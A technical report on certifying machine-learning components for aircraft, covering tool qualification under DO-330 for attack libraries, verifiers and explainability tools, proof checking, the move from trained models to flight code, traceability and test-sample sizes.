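TQL-5 requires little documentation of how the tool was developed. *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), notes that DO-330 calls for a separate tool qualification plan only for TQL-1 to TQL-4. According to another FAS paper, quality assurance applies at every level, although TQL-5 needs no tool development plans or standards. The user also has to keep the tool under configuration control and record its known problems, because an unrecorded change or an overlooked fault would undermine the test results.

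TQL-4 requires the tool's developer to describe everything the tool does, including functions the project never uses. The developer must also give some detail of the tool's architecture and verify that the tool matches the description.

For an attack tool on the runway detector, the operational requirements might include:

- The tool shall keep every pixel value within 20 grey levels of the original.
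- The tool shall save every image it tries on which a corner is more than two pixels off and the four copies of the network agree.
- The tool shall run 40 steps from each of five starting points and shall report any run that stops early as incomplete.

The third is easy to forget. If the program runs out of memory halfway through and reports no failures, the result looks exactly like that of a completed search that found none.

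The small examples used earlier to explain attacks are good tests of the tool. For the three-input component, it should find a failure with a limit of 0.067 per input but none with a limit of 0.066. The component that rounds its inputs is a harder test, because a gradient search misses its failure. If the project relies on the tool finding no failures, it needs another operational requirement that the tool warn the user when the gradient contains no information.

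### An open-source toolkit against the list

The attack library ART is a fair test case because it is one of the better-maintained toolkits. A project that wants to cite ART's clean results at level C would need to qualify the library at TQL-5.

| Needed for TQL-5 | What ART provides | What the project has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements | Documentation of each function | Requirements for this detector and this claim |
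| Tests against them | The developers' own automated tests | Tests with known answers, mainly for corner positions |
| Controlled installation | A numbered Python package | A frozen copy with PyTorch, all other dependencies and the graphics driver |
| Configuration control | Public version history | An archive under the project's control |
| Known-problem records | A public list of reported bugs | A review of each open bug for its effect on this use |
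| Quality assurance | Nothing the project can rely on | The project's own audits |

Nothing in the table rules ART out. The project has to do most of the work, but it would also have to write the requirements and tests for a commercial tool. The bug review may be the most tedious part because it must also cover PyTorch. ART does little arithmetic itself and uses PyTorch, a much larger program with many more open bugs, to compute the gradients. Most of those bugs concern functions that the search never calls, but the project has to confirm this.

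TQL-4 would be much harder. ART contains dozens of attacks, plus defences and other functions, and the project would have to describe and verify all of them to use one. Writing a new tool that contains only the projected gradient search, which takes about a page of code, would be better. The project would then control the tool's requirements and design from the start. The new tool would still call PyTorch, and the authority may want to know why the project trusts PyTorch.

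Qualification at TQL-5 depends more on the tests than on how the tool was written. In principle, a team could qualify even vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding assistant, but the tests would have to be severe. A verifier's operational requirements should include never reporting a proof when a counterexample exists. NeuralSAT's false proofs on SoundnessBench would have violated that requirement.

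### Whether an explainability tool can qualify

The classification depends on how the explanation is used. A tool whose heatmaps are used only to suggest tests needs no qualification. If the heatmaps are cited as evidence, the tool falls under criterion 3, and if clean heatmaps are also used to justify testing at fewer airfields, criterion 2 applies. An explanation that the aircraft shows to the pilot comes from airborne software rather than a tool, so that software must meet DO-178C at its own assurance level.

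It is fairly easy to show that an explainability tool calculates correctly. In integrated gradients, the credits of all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. In the example f = a·b, they add up to 1 with either baseline. A tester can check this sum on any image and, for small components, calculate the individual credits by hand.

The objective about relevance is much harder to meet, because the applicant would have to show that the calculation supports the claim, for example that a bright area on the runway means the network relies on the runway. Guided backpropagation could pass every test of its arithmetic and still fail the randomisation tests. Those tests and planted cues are the most promising checks of relevance, but no authority has agreed how many a tool must pass. Until one does, an applicant cannot achieve TQL-5 for this use.

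### Frequent releases

DO-330 requires an impact analysis when the tool or the computer environment it runs in changes. This is manageable for a tool with occasional releases, but research tools change quickly.

The open-source verifier ESBMC gives an idea of the pace of development. It searches for errors in C programs and could be useful for checking the conventional code around a network. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, trace its history from 2009. Version 1.22 entered a verification competition in 2014, and by 2018 the developers had re-engineered nearly all of it for version 5.0. It reached version 7.7 in 2025 and now supports nine programming languages and six interchangeable solvers. Dantas and colleagues, who include the tool's founder, count 43 competition awards and list compliance with safety standards and the long-term upkeep of open-source software among the remaining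 challenges.

A project that qualified version 1.22 in 2014 could have reused very little of its evidence for version 5.0. But a project that stays with the old version misses later corrections, including any that stop the tool from reporting false proofs. An aircraft programme can easily last longer than the four years between those two versions.

Automated tests reduce the conflict. If the project can rerun all its qualification tests overnight, moving to a new release takes a review of the changes, one test run and some paperwork. Pothon notes that separating the user's checks from the developer's also makes it easier to renew a qualification after a workstation upgrade. A team can also keep two versions, a frozen, qualified one for results that it wants credit for and the latest one for finding bugs. If the latest version finds a failure that the qualified one missed, the engineer can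 replay it.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A team can avoid qualifying a large, changing verifier by having it write out a proof. A small separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step. Only the checker needs qualification, because it rejects wrong proofs, including any caused by bugs in the verifier.

This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Take the earlier network

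z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

and the requirement z ≤ 0.6. The verifier has to discover that splitting at x = 0 helps, and then find the right way to combine the available inequalities. The proof it writes could be as short as this:

- **Case x ≤ 0:** both neurons are off, so z = 0.
- **Case x ≥ 0:** call the second neuron's output w, so that z = x − 2w. A ReLU output satisfies w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x − 0.5. Multiply each inequality by 1 and add them.

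The addition gives 2w ≥ x − 0.5, so z ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is below 0.6. The checker only has to add and multiply inequalities and confirm that the two cases cover every permitted x. If a bug made the verifier write the multipliers 0.5 and 1.5, the same addition would give z ≤ 0.75 − 0.5x, and this bound is 0.75 at x = 0. That doesn't establish the requirement, so the checker would reject the proof.

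The proof-producing version of Marabou works on this principle, using Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. Omri Isac, Guy Katz and colleagues described it in 2022 and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. They reported that it produced proofs in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Members of the same group later helped write a proof checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker's logic correct.

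Besides the added running time, the team has to store and check a separate proof for every claim. A proof with 100,000 cases and 1,000 multipliers per case, at 8 bytes per multiplier, takes up 800 megabytes. The overhead was low on the small ACAS Xu networks but may not stay low on much larger image networks.

The checker also can't detect a mistake made before the proof begins. If the verifier misreads the network file, it may produce a valid proof about the wrong network. *Proof Certificates* describes how Kind 2, a model checker that verifies system designs, addresses this by producing two kinds of certificate. One covers the translation of the design into the tool's internal form, and the other covers the property. A network verifier would need similar certificates, and the checker should use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

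NASA funded a study of two ways to meet qualification requirements for the model checker Kind 2. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal verification tools had rarely been qualified, and that Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated a qualification between 2014 and 2016. In one exercise, described in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the other, they had Kind 2 produce certificates and checked those with a separate proof checker, so that only the proof checker would need to be qualified.

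The second route looks better for network verifiers, particularly at level A. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, which is realistic for a small checker but not for a research verifier that changes every year. Tinelli (2015) notes in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* that verification tools often depend on other organisations' tools. With a proof checker, those tools don't have to be trusted either.

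The same idea can protect conventional code around the network, such as the brightness monitor. NASA's Copilot software generates monitors in C from a short description. In just under a year, Scott, Perez and colleagues built a companion tool that tries to prove that each monitor's C code behaves as described (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025). Running it on Copilot's own test examples exposed memory errors and wrong code. In one case, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the description required 0. The Copilot team has fixed these bugs.

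Their companion tool is much larger than a proof checker because it relies on general-purpose solvers and a program that simulates the compiled code. A project that used it to avoid qualifying Copilot's code generator would have to justify trusting all of this software. But the companion tool can only miss errors, whereas the code generator can insert them, so at level C the project would need TQL-5 instead of TQL-3.

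### AI-based tools

Most of the tools discussed so far are ordinary programs, but some are AI themselves, such as the neural network that generates taxiway images for a verifier, or the generative model used to suggest ways a system could fail. DO-330 has no special provisions for AI-based tools.

In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it wants each area of aviation to decide, based on risk, whether an AI-based tool needs qualification. The paper covers tools used by approved organisations, such as those approved to design, build, maintain or operate aircraft. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

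This is close to the DO-178C rule but describes the check more strictly. "Fully" would exclude a reviewer who samples one output in ten, and "independently" might exclude the engineer who ran the tool. The image generator is a difficult case because looking at sample images can't show that it covers every condition the proof needs. EASA doesn't say what qualifying such a tool would involve.

*End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, from the French electronics company Thales, calls for a common framework for qualifying AI-powered engineering tools, modelled on ED-215, the European edition of DO-330. The framework would set criteria for accuracy, robustness and reliability, methods for verifying outputs, and requirements for traceability. Thales also advises against using AI both to write requirements and to validate them, because the two tools could miss the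 same errors. The same caution applies if one generative model supplies both the training images and the test scenarios for a runway detector.

Thales co-chairs the working group behind ED-324 with Airbus, so its view carries some weight, but its proposal covers tools that contain AI and wouldn't change how ART or Marabou is treated. Standards writers outside aviation have also started to address tools that contain AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, cites a draft standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

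### Qualified tools so far

There is no public record of anyone qualifying an adversarial testing tool, a neural network verifier or an explainability tool under DO-330. A company may have done so privately, since developers prepare qualification evidence for one project and have little reason to publish it. The closest public examples are simulated qualifications, and none involves a neural network. One is the Kind 2 study. NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* describes a two-year project that simulated the qualification of two more sets of formal verification tools and examined how to reduce the risk of using several tools in a chain.

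At level C, the qualification standard is probably not the main obstacle. Apart from code generators and perhaps training software, every use considered here needs at most TQL-5, which a determined team could reach with an open-source attack tool or verifier. For conventional software, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) notes that DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets applicants claim credit for formal methods without defending them as an alternative approach. For neural networks, the applicant must first agree with the authority which objective would be met by a proof or by a search that finds no failures, because without that agreement qualifying the tool earns no credit.

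## Carrying models and test evidence into the certified toolchain

Engineers usually apply attacks, proofs and heatmaps to the trained model in Python, but the aircraft runs an implemented model in compiled code. To use the results in a certification case, they have to show that the two models behave alike. They also have to link each result to a requirement and to an exact version of the network.

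### From the graphics processor to the flight computer

If a team trains the runway detector's second network twice on the same data, using graphics processors and PyTorch, a Python machine-learning framework, the two runs can end with slightly different weights. The processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions, which affects rounding, can vary from run to run. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, but gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a level C runway detector developed in PyTorch's deterministic mode, which is meant to make runs repeatable.

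The team then exports the network to an exchange format, usually ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file holds the trained weights and a graph of operators, such as convolution or addition, that shows how data pass from one to the next. The exporter has to match PyTorch's operators to ONNX operators, which may behave slightly differently. For example, software packages use different conventions for mapping pixel positions when resizing an image. If a network shrinks an image to a quarter of its width, mixing two common conventions shifts everything by 0.375 of an output pixel, almost a fifth of the runway detector's two-pixel error limit.

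The team may store the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. A code generator then turns the graph into C and sets the order of the additions. The compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

| Step | What can change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining in Python | Every weight | All robustness and explanation results |
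| Export to ONNX | Meaning of an operator | Comparison of outputs on test images, and known failures |
| Conversion to fewer bits | Every weight and intermediate value | Attack searches, proofs and heatmaps |
| Code generation | Order of additions, approximations of functions such as the exponential | Comparison of outputs, and any result that passed narrowly |
| Compilation | Rounding of intermediate results | The same checks, with the final compiler settings |
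| Flight computer | Hardware arithmetic and timing | Known failures, narrow passes and a sample of the rest |

### How rounding can reverse a decision

The toy component used earlier to explain attacks reports a runway when 0.6a − 0.4b + 0.2c − 0.2 is positive. Suppose its decision at a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3 must hold when each input changes by up to 0.06. The lowest score in that range is 0.008, at (0.44, 0.26, 0.24), so the trained model just passes.

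Now suppose the flight computer stores the four numbers in the formula with four bits each, in steps of 0.125.

| | Trained model | Implemented model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the formula | 0.6, −0.4, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.625, −0.375, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Score at the original input | 0.08 | 0.0625 |
| Score at the worst permitted point | 0.008 | −0.0125 |
| Change per input that brings the score to zero | 0.067 | 0.05 |

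Both models predict a runway for the original input, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show a difference between them. But the implemented model violates the robustness requirement that the trained model met.

Four bits is very coarse, and 8 or 16 bits would change each weight far less, but a real network has millions of weights, and each layer passes its rounding errors to the next. Whether these errors could change the test result depends on their size relative to the margin. In this example, the trained and implemented models' scores differ by at most 0.0235 anywhere in the permitted range, so the implemented model would have been certain to pass if the trained model's worst score had been above 0.0235.

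### Semantics preservation

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA turn this comparison of errors and margins into a general method. They say an implementation preserves a model's semantics if it follows the model's description and still meets every accuracy limit that the trained model met, even if it does not reproduce every digit.

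For each accuracy measure, the engineer reserves part of the permitted error as a budget g:

if trained model's error ≤ R − g, and the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, then implemented model's error ≤ R

where R is the limit. When the measure is the largest single error, g equals ε. If the trained runway detector is never more than 1.7 pixels off and the limit is 2, the implementation may differ from it by up to 0.3 pixels. An engineer can check this without labelled images, because the comparison involves only the two models' outputs.

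For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues give the budget as

g = ε² + 2ε · |bias|

where the bias is the trained model's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. This budget is too small in the worst case. Suppose the trained model's errors on two inputs are +1 and −1, so the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. If the implementation adds 0.1 to one output and subtracts 0.1 from the other, the errors can become +1.1 and −1.1. The mean squared error is then 1.21, an increase of 0.21, but the formula allows for only 0.01. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives a safe budget, which in this case is exactly 0.21.

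The difference matters for the team's main example, a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. The network's tightest limit is on how much of the variation in weight it explains, and the budget for that measure contains the same bias term. The published value of ε is 0.008, but the corrected value would be about 0.003.

| Number format | Largest difference between the models | Within 0.008? | Within 0.003? |
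|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes | Borderline |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No | No |

The 32-bit version passes either way by a wide margin. It is the only version in the table that ran on the embedded processor, while the others ran on an ordinary server.

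These differences were measured on 4,288 test samples, and the researchers acknowledge that a test set may not be enough to verify an implementation. Adversarial testing could help by using a black-box search to look for inputs on which the trained and implemented models disagree most.

### Which earlier results carry over

Suppose the runway detector's two models never place a corner more than 0.1 pixels apart. With an error limit of two pixels, the engineer can then sort the earlier results:

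- An image on which the trained model was more than 2.1 pixels off is still a failure.
- An image on which it was less than 1.9 pixels off is still a pass.
- Anything in between has to run again on the implemented model.

A proof that the error stays below 1.9 pixels also carries over, provided the 0.1-pixel difference holds for every input the proof covers, which a comparison on test images can't establish.

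Occlusion heatmaps mostly carry over. Each value is the difference between the error on a covered image and the error on the original, so it can change by at most 0.2 pixels if the two models' outputs also differ by no more than 0.1 pixels on the covered images. Gradient heatmaps have no such bound, because two models with nearly equal outputs can have very different gradients.

### An exact copy of a helicopter model

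The 2025 paper describes a bit-for-bit copy of the trained model as a hard constraint on development. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) nevertheless adopt this constraint in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, requiring the implemented model's output to be identical to the trained model's. Their network estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters recorded over 25 time steps. They assume level C.

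The usual version of this kind of network uses exponentials, which different computers approximate differently, and lets some intermediate values grow without limit. The team replaced the functions responsible with clamps, which limit values to a fixed range using only comparisons. This makes the code faster and the ranges of its values predictable. It also produces a different network, so robustness tests should wait until after such a change.

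Valot and colleagues connect the machine-learning requirements to DO-178C by treating them as identical to the software's high-level requirements, so ordinary software tests can trace to them. For example, the average error must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and one estimate must take less than a millisecond. Shifting every input by the smallest step the computer can represent must change the output by less than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

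Their "robustness" requirement is only that no intermediate value or output may leave its specified range. This is worth checking but much narrower than EASA's LM-13. A network could satisfy it and still give a badly wrong weight when a sensor drifts. A certifier who reads "robustness verified" in such a project should ask which definition of robustness was used.

The team stores the weights as a separate data item under DO-178C, so retraining does not change the code or require repeating the code reviews. The team must still repeat all the adversarial testing after retraining, because the results depend on the weights.

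### Code generators and accelerators

Open-source code generators support only part of ONNX. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the exported file before using a generator. None of the generators they considered supported the recurrent network in their weight estimator, so they rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool from Ansys. Manual rebuilding can introduce mistakes, which is another reason to compare outputs afterwards.

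ACETONE, developed at ONERA with partners including Airbus, reads ONNX and three other formats and writes plain C, one layer after another. It handles feed-forward networks, in which data never loop back. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that a timing tool can calculate an upper limit on the code's execution time. The new version spreads layers over several processor cores without changing each layer's code, so the order of arithmetic within a layer stays the same.

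Speed is the main limitation. For a network modelled on the image classifier GoogLeNet, using four cores reduced the calculated upper limit on processing time by only 8%, to 2.68 × 10¹⁰ cycles, because two early layers account for most of the computation and the cores could not share it. At a billion cycles per second, that limit is 27 seconds per image, while the landing aid receives six images a second. The timing tool does not support the team's test board, so the limit applies to a different processor. Measurements on the board also showed an 8% gain from using four cores.

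Larger image networks therefore need an accelerator, a circuit built for multiplying matrices. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open design that runs on reprogrammable chips, and Daedalean uses an accelerator inspired by it. The VTA originally depended on the compiler TVM. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) argues that TVM makes too many transformations to trace easily, and presents a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection.

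In that version of the VTA, inputs and weights are 8-bit and sums are 32-bit, but the hardware truncates each sum to 8 bits for output. If it keeps only the lowest eight bits, a sum of 200 comes out as −56, so the compiler has to scale or cap the values first. An attack that drives sums towards the limits of the 8-bit range may succeed on the accelerator and fail in Python. In *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026), Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues use 32-bit integers instead and extend the compiler to handle a complete object detector. They ran the detector in a simulator and still have to move it to real hardware.

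AIDGE is a broader French platform that covers training, optimisation and code generation. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues object in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* that PyTorch and TensorFlow leave deployment to extra modules that are either proprietary or hard to inspect. AIDGE is meant to give the same result every time, keep each layer's name from the model through to the source code, and generate documents for the certification case. These were goals in a preliminary analysis, and the project behind the platform runs until 2027.

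### A safer version of ONNX

Valot and colleagues describe a model at four levels of detail. The top level is the mathematics, and the others add the number formats, the order of operations, and how the hardware carries them out. ONNX covers the mathematics, though some operators lack important details. It records number formats but does not define what happens when a value exceeds its format's range, as when 1 is added to 127 in a signed 8-bit integer.

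A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter profile for safety-related systems. In January 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* described the effort as still embryonic. The SONNX repository now contains descriptions of operators such as addition, convolution and matrix multiplication in words, mathematics and examples. Formal specifications follow from these descriptions. Jenn presented initial results in *SONNX* at a 2026 conference, and Critical Software, a company in the group, is working on machine-checkable proofs about operators.

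The profile would be very useful to people who write exporters, code generators and verifiers, because they could all test against one definition. However, the repository's example of a formally specified network is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a runway detector.

### What MathWorks and Ansys offer

Commercial tools avoid some of the conversions. MathWorks' MATLAB can import ONNX networks, run robustness checks on them and generate C or C++ code. MathWorks also sells a qualification kit for DO-178C projects, but a buyer should check whether it covers the neural-network functions the project needs.

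With SCADE, engineers instead draw the calculation as a model with a precisely defined meaning, and a code generator with a long record in certified avionics turns it into C. This is attractive for a small network like the helicopter weight estimator, but for an image network with dozens of layers, somebody would first have to build the model or automate its construction. With either vendor's tools, the team still has to compare the implemented model with the one it attacked in Python.

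### Linking a result to the certification case

The test log has to make the same journey as the model. A useful record of one failure on the runway detector might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | RD-31, corners within two pixels under brightness offsets |
| Input | Saved image and its checksum, approach 112, frame 340 |
| Model | Checksums of the weights, the ONNX file and the compiled program |
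| Search | Tool version, settings and random seed |
| Result | 2.4 pixels off in Python, 2.5 on the flight computer |
| Decision | Retrain, and update entry H-7 in the hazard log |

The brightness test described earlier runs the network about 6.4 million times, so nobody will review a record for every run. The team can link the whole test to the requirement and keep individual records for failures and narrow passes. The record for a heatmap also needs the method and the baseline, and it should point to the test the heatmap prompted.

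Agogino lists existing NASA tools for the certification side, including FRET, which turns requirements in ordinary language into formal ones, and AdvoCATE, which links hazards to requirements and stores safety arguments with evidence logs. Attack libraries such as ART don't write to these logs automatically, so each project has to build the connection.

### The runway sign reader

The sign reader of Dmitriev and colleagues is the most complete attempt to make these links for a level C component. The team wrote requirements for the images as well as the software. The datasets had to include three named airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and several ranges of distance. They kept the requirements in a commercial database and the image versions in DVC, an open-source tool for large files. The team's own program, DataTrace, linked the requirements to the image versions through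 a tag on each image.

The resulting table shows how such links help a reviewer. It lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow, for a total of 480, but the counts for time of day add up to 552. Apparently 72 images have no weather tag, or the table contains a mistake, and a certifier would want to know which. The data are also thin, with only about six images of snow in the afternoon if weather and time of day are independent.

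Tracing reaches the images but not the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as the software design. AVSI would probably not accept the datasets as requirements, since it rejects a training set as a substitute for a specification.

The team analysed 23 objectives, mostly ones that level C adds to level D. By its own assessment, it met 14 directly. It covered four more, on the executable code, only by testing the models before deployment. It used the system's two-network architecture to justify the remaining five, which include objectives on traceability and test coverage.

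The case for level C therefore depends on the two networks not making the same mistake. The team sensibly used different simulators, network designs and developers to make shared mistakes less likely. But attack images often fool more than one network, and both simulators could render wet signs badly in the same way. An adversarial search for images on which both networks give the same wrong answer would test the argument directly. The study does not include such a search, and it leaves out the objectives for source code, so the link between robustness evidence and the flight computer is still missing.

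### Processes, scores and platforms

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) presents a framework from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The programme drew its testing process in Capella, a systems-engineering tool, so that system engineers and machine-learning engineers can follow the same steps. A robustness requirement sets the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of disturbance. The engineer selects a tool, disturbs the test data, and compares the results with those on undisturbed data. One tool uses ART for attacks, and another simulates noise, camera vibration and lost pixels.

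If the model narrowly misses the limit, the process lets the engineer reduce the disturbance until it passes. This is a good way to find how much disturbance the model tolerates, but in a certification case it would weaken the requirement after the fact, so the original failure has to stay on record. The programme tried the framework on industrial tasks such as weld inspection, but the detailed results are confidential. Capella holds the process, and Awadid and Robert describe no automatic link from a test result to an aircraft requirement.

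In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues combine automatic checks and human reviews into a single score. Their example, a level D system that identifies vehicles from a surveillance aircraft, scored 74.7 out of 100. They call this moderate assurance and consider it sufficient for level D.

| Process | Score | Weight |
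|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |

An average is the wrong way to judge compliance, because here good test results offset a quality assurance score that is insufficient on the researchers' own scale. With no configuration management, the system would still have scored 65.5, or "limited assurance". Under DO-178C, an applicant has to satisfy each applicable objective, and good test results are of little use if nobody knows which version of the network was tested. The robustness score of 92 also leaves out adversarial cases. The automatic checks are still useful, particularly for showing a team which evidence is missing.

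*TrustME*, a project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with Airbus and other partners, focuses on record-keeping. Its platform is intended to track where data came from, keep versions of models and datasets, run checks and write reports that auditors can use. Avionics developers need these functions too, but TrustME is aimed at AI in aircraft production, such as automated inspection.

### Why the tools are still disconnected

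Engineers have made the most progress on incompatible formats. They can now convert a small feed-forward network from ONNX to C and run it on an embedded processor. When Valot and colleagues tested one such network, the outputs of the C code generated by two open-source tools, ACETONE and onnx2c, differed from the trained model's by less than one part in a million on the output scale. Recurrent networks still need manual work, and the open accelerator compiler has so far been used only in simulation.

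The lack of a settled standard is also becoming less of a problem. Although ED-324 is still a draft, projects such as the helicopter weight estimator already follow its structure. But neither the draft nor EASA's guidance prescribes particular tools or methods, so two companies could both comply yet keep their evidence in incompatible forms.

Fast releases will continue. According to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), ONNX had gone through 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. TVM's developers dropped support for the VTA. A stable profile like SONNX would protect the model's description from such changes, but attack libraries and training frameworks will keep changing.

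The small market may be harder to change. Perotto and colleagues note that mainstream machine-learning research concentrates on large models in the cloud, and avionics developers are few by comparison. French public funding for AIDGE and Confiance.ai and German public funding for TrustME fill part of the gap, but grants usually end long before an aircraft leaves service. Commercial suppliers that also sell to carmakers are probably better placed to maintain a tool for decades, if they see enough demand.

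Missing requirements remain the hardest cause to fix, because better software cannot supply them. A tool can link a heatmap to a requirement only if someone has written a requirement about what the network should rely on. For the runway detector, this might be that blurring everything outside the runway shall move no corner by more than one pixel. An engineer could test that requirement on the flight computer and trace the Buochs heatmaps to it.

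## Estimating and reducing the extra assurance work

Someone has to write such a requirement, justify its numbers, run the tests, and rerun them whenever the network changes. A project manager can't determine from published figures how many hours this takes, but can work out what the hours depend on and how to reduce them.

### Where the extra work comes from

| Work | What makes it grow | What makes it recur |
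|---|---|---|
| Writing robustness requirements | Number of disturbances that need a range and an error limit | A new camera, region or use |
| Connecting the tools | Number of tools and file formats | A new release of any of them |
| Checking unqualified output by hand | Number of results cited as evidence | Every model version |
| Repeating evidence | Number of results that depend on the weights or the hardware | Retraining, or a move to another computer |
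| Satisfying two authorities | Differences in what they ask for | Every new issue of their guidance |

Much of the work on requirements is measurement. Even the simple brightness requirement for the runway detector needed an error limit from the safety assessment and evidence of how much the camera's exposure varies in flight. Requirements for haze, glare, blur and dirt each need the same kinds of limit and evidence.

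An attack library, a verifier and a heatmap tool each have to load the model, read limits from the requirements database and send test cases to the flight computer. That makes nine connections to write, and a new release of one tool can break three of them.

A team can either check a tool's output by hand or qualify the tool. Suppose checking the output takes h hours per model version, while qualifying the tool takes Q hours once and r hours per version to rerun its tests. Qualification saves time once the number of versions exceeds Q/(h − r). If Q is six times h and r is a tenth of h, that happens at the seventh version. This comparison only applies to output that a person can check, such as generated code. It doesn't apply to an attack search, because nobody can confirm by hand that the search missed nothing.

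Moving an unchanged network also adds assurance work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the computer or the development environment, and an earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

### Published hours and costs

A search found published figures on hours and savings for conventional software, but none for qualifying a tool under DO-330 or for assuring a learned component.

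*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates that low-level testing of 250,000 lines of code takes 50 person-years. At 25 lines per procedure, that is about one working day for each of 10,000 procedures. The paper uses this figure to motivate automating those tests, so it is unlikely to be a low estimate.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists savings from formal verification of conventional avionics code. Dassault-Aviation saves roughly a person-month per software release, and automation at Collins Aerospace can save hundreds of person-days on systems with thousands of test cases. Airbus has published no financial estimate for replacing unit tests with proofs. Industry surveys report typical savings of 30–50%.

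*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes a small prototype that took about half the average industry effort for level C. But the team chose which objectives to meet, so part of the saving may come from work it left out.

None of these figures transfers to a learned component. An estimate per line of code would make a neural network seem to need almost no assurance work, because the code that runs it is a few small loops and the difficult part is in the data and the weights. A pilot project would give a better estimate. The team could take one robustness requirement from first draft to a result on the flight computer and record the hours for each kind of work in the table. It should then retrain the network and record the hours again, because the second set shows how much work every later version will take.

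### How many tests a failure rate needs

The 3/n rule gives a minimum for the testing, and its exact form takes one line to derive. If a component fails on a share p of approaches, the chance that n independent approaches produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Total with four retrainings and no reuse |
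|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 1.5 million |

A single failure raises the 3,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

If an aircraft can fly ten approaches an hour, 3,000 approaches take 300 flight hours and 300,000 take 30,000. Even the smaller test may need more than 300 hours, because approaches to one runway on one afternoon share the same light and weather and are not independent. For flight controls, Levy and Perl give a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Ruling out a higher rate would take three billion hours without a failure, which no test programme could fly.

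Pai calculates a sample size for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. The network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the safety target, but Pai sets the requirement at 10%. The measured miss rate may differ from the true rate by half that gap, or 1.2 percentage points. If the chance of a larger difference must be at most 1 in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 26,393 independent images.

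Doubling the permitted difference cuts the number of images to a quarter. By the same reasoning, a network required to miss no more than 7.6% of test images would need only about 6,600, so a more accurate network can be tested with fewer images.

That count covers single images. Directly testing the system's target of one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations would take about 15,000 operations without a miss.

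### Retraining and reuse

A team that retrains four times has five versions to test. Whether it needs five fresh sets of approaches depends on why it retrained:

- If engineers changed the training in response to test failures, the old approaches no longer count as independent test data.
- If a new lens changed the images, the old recordings no longer represent what the camera sees.
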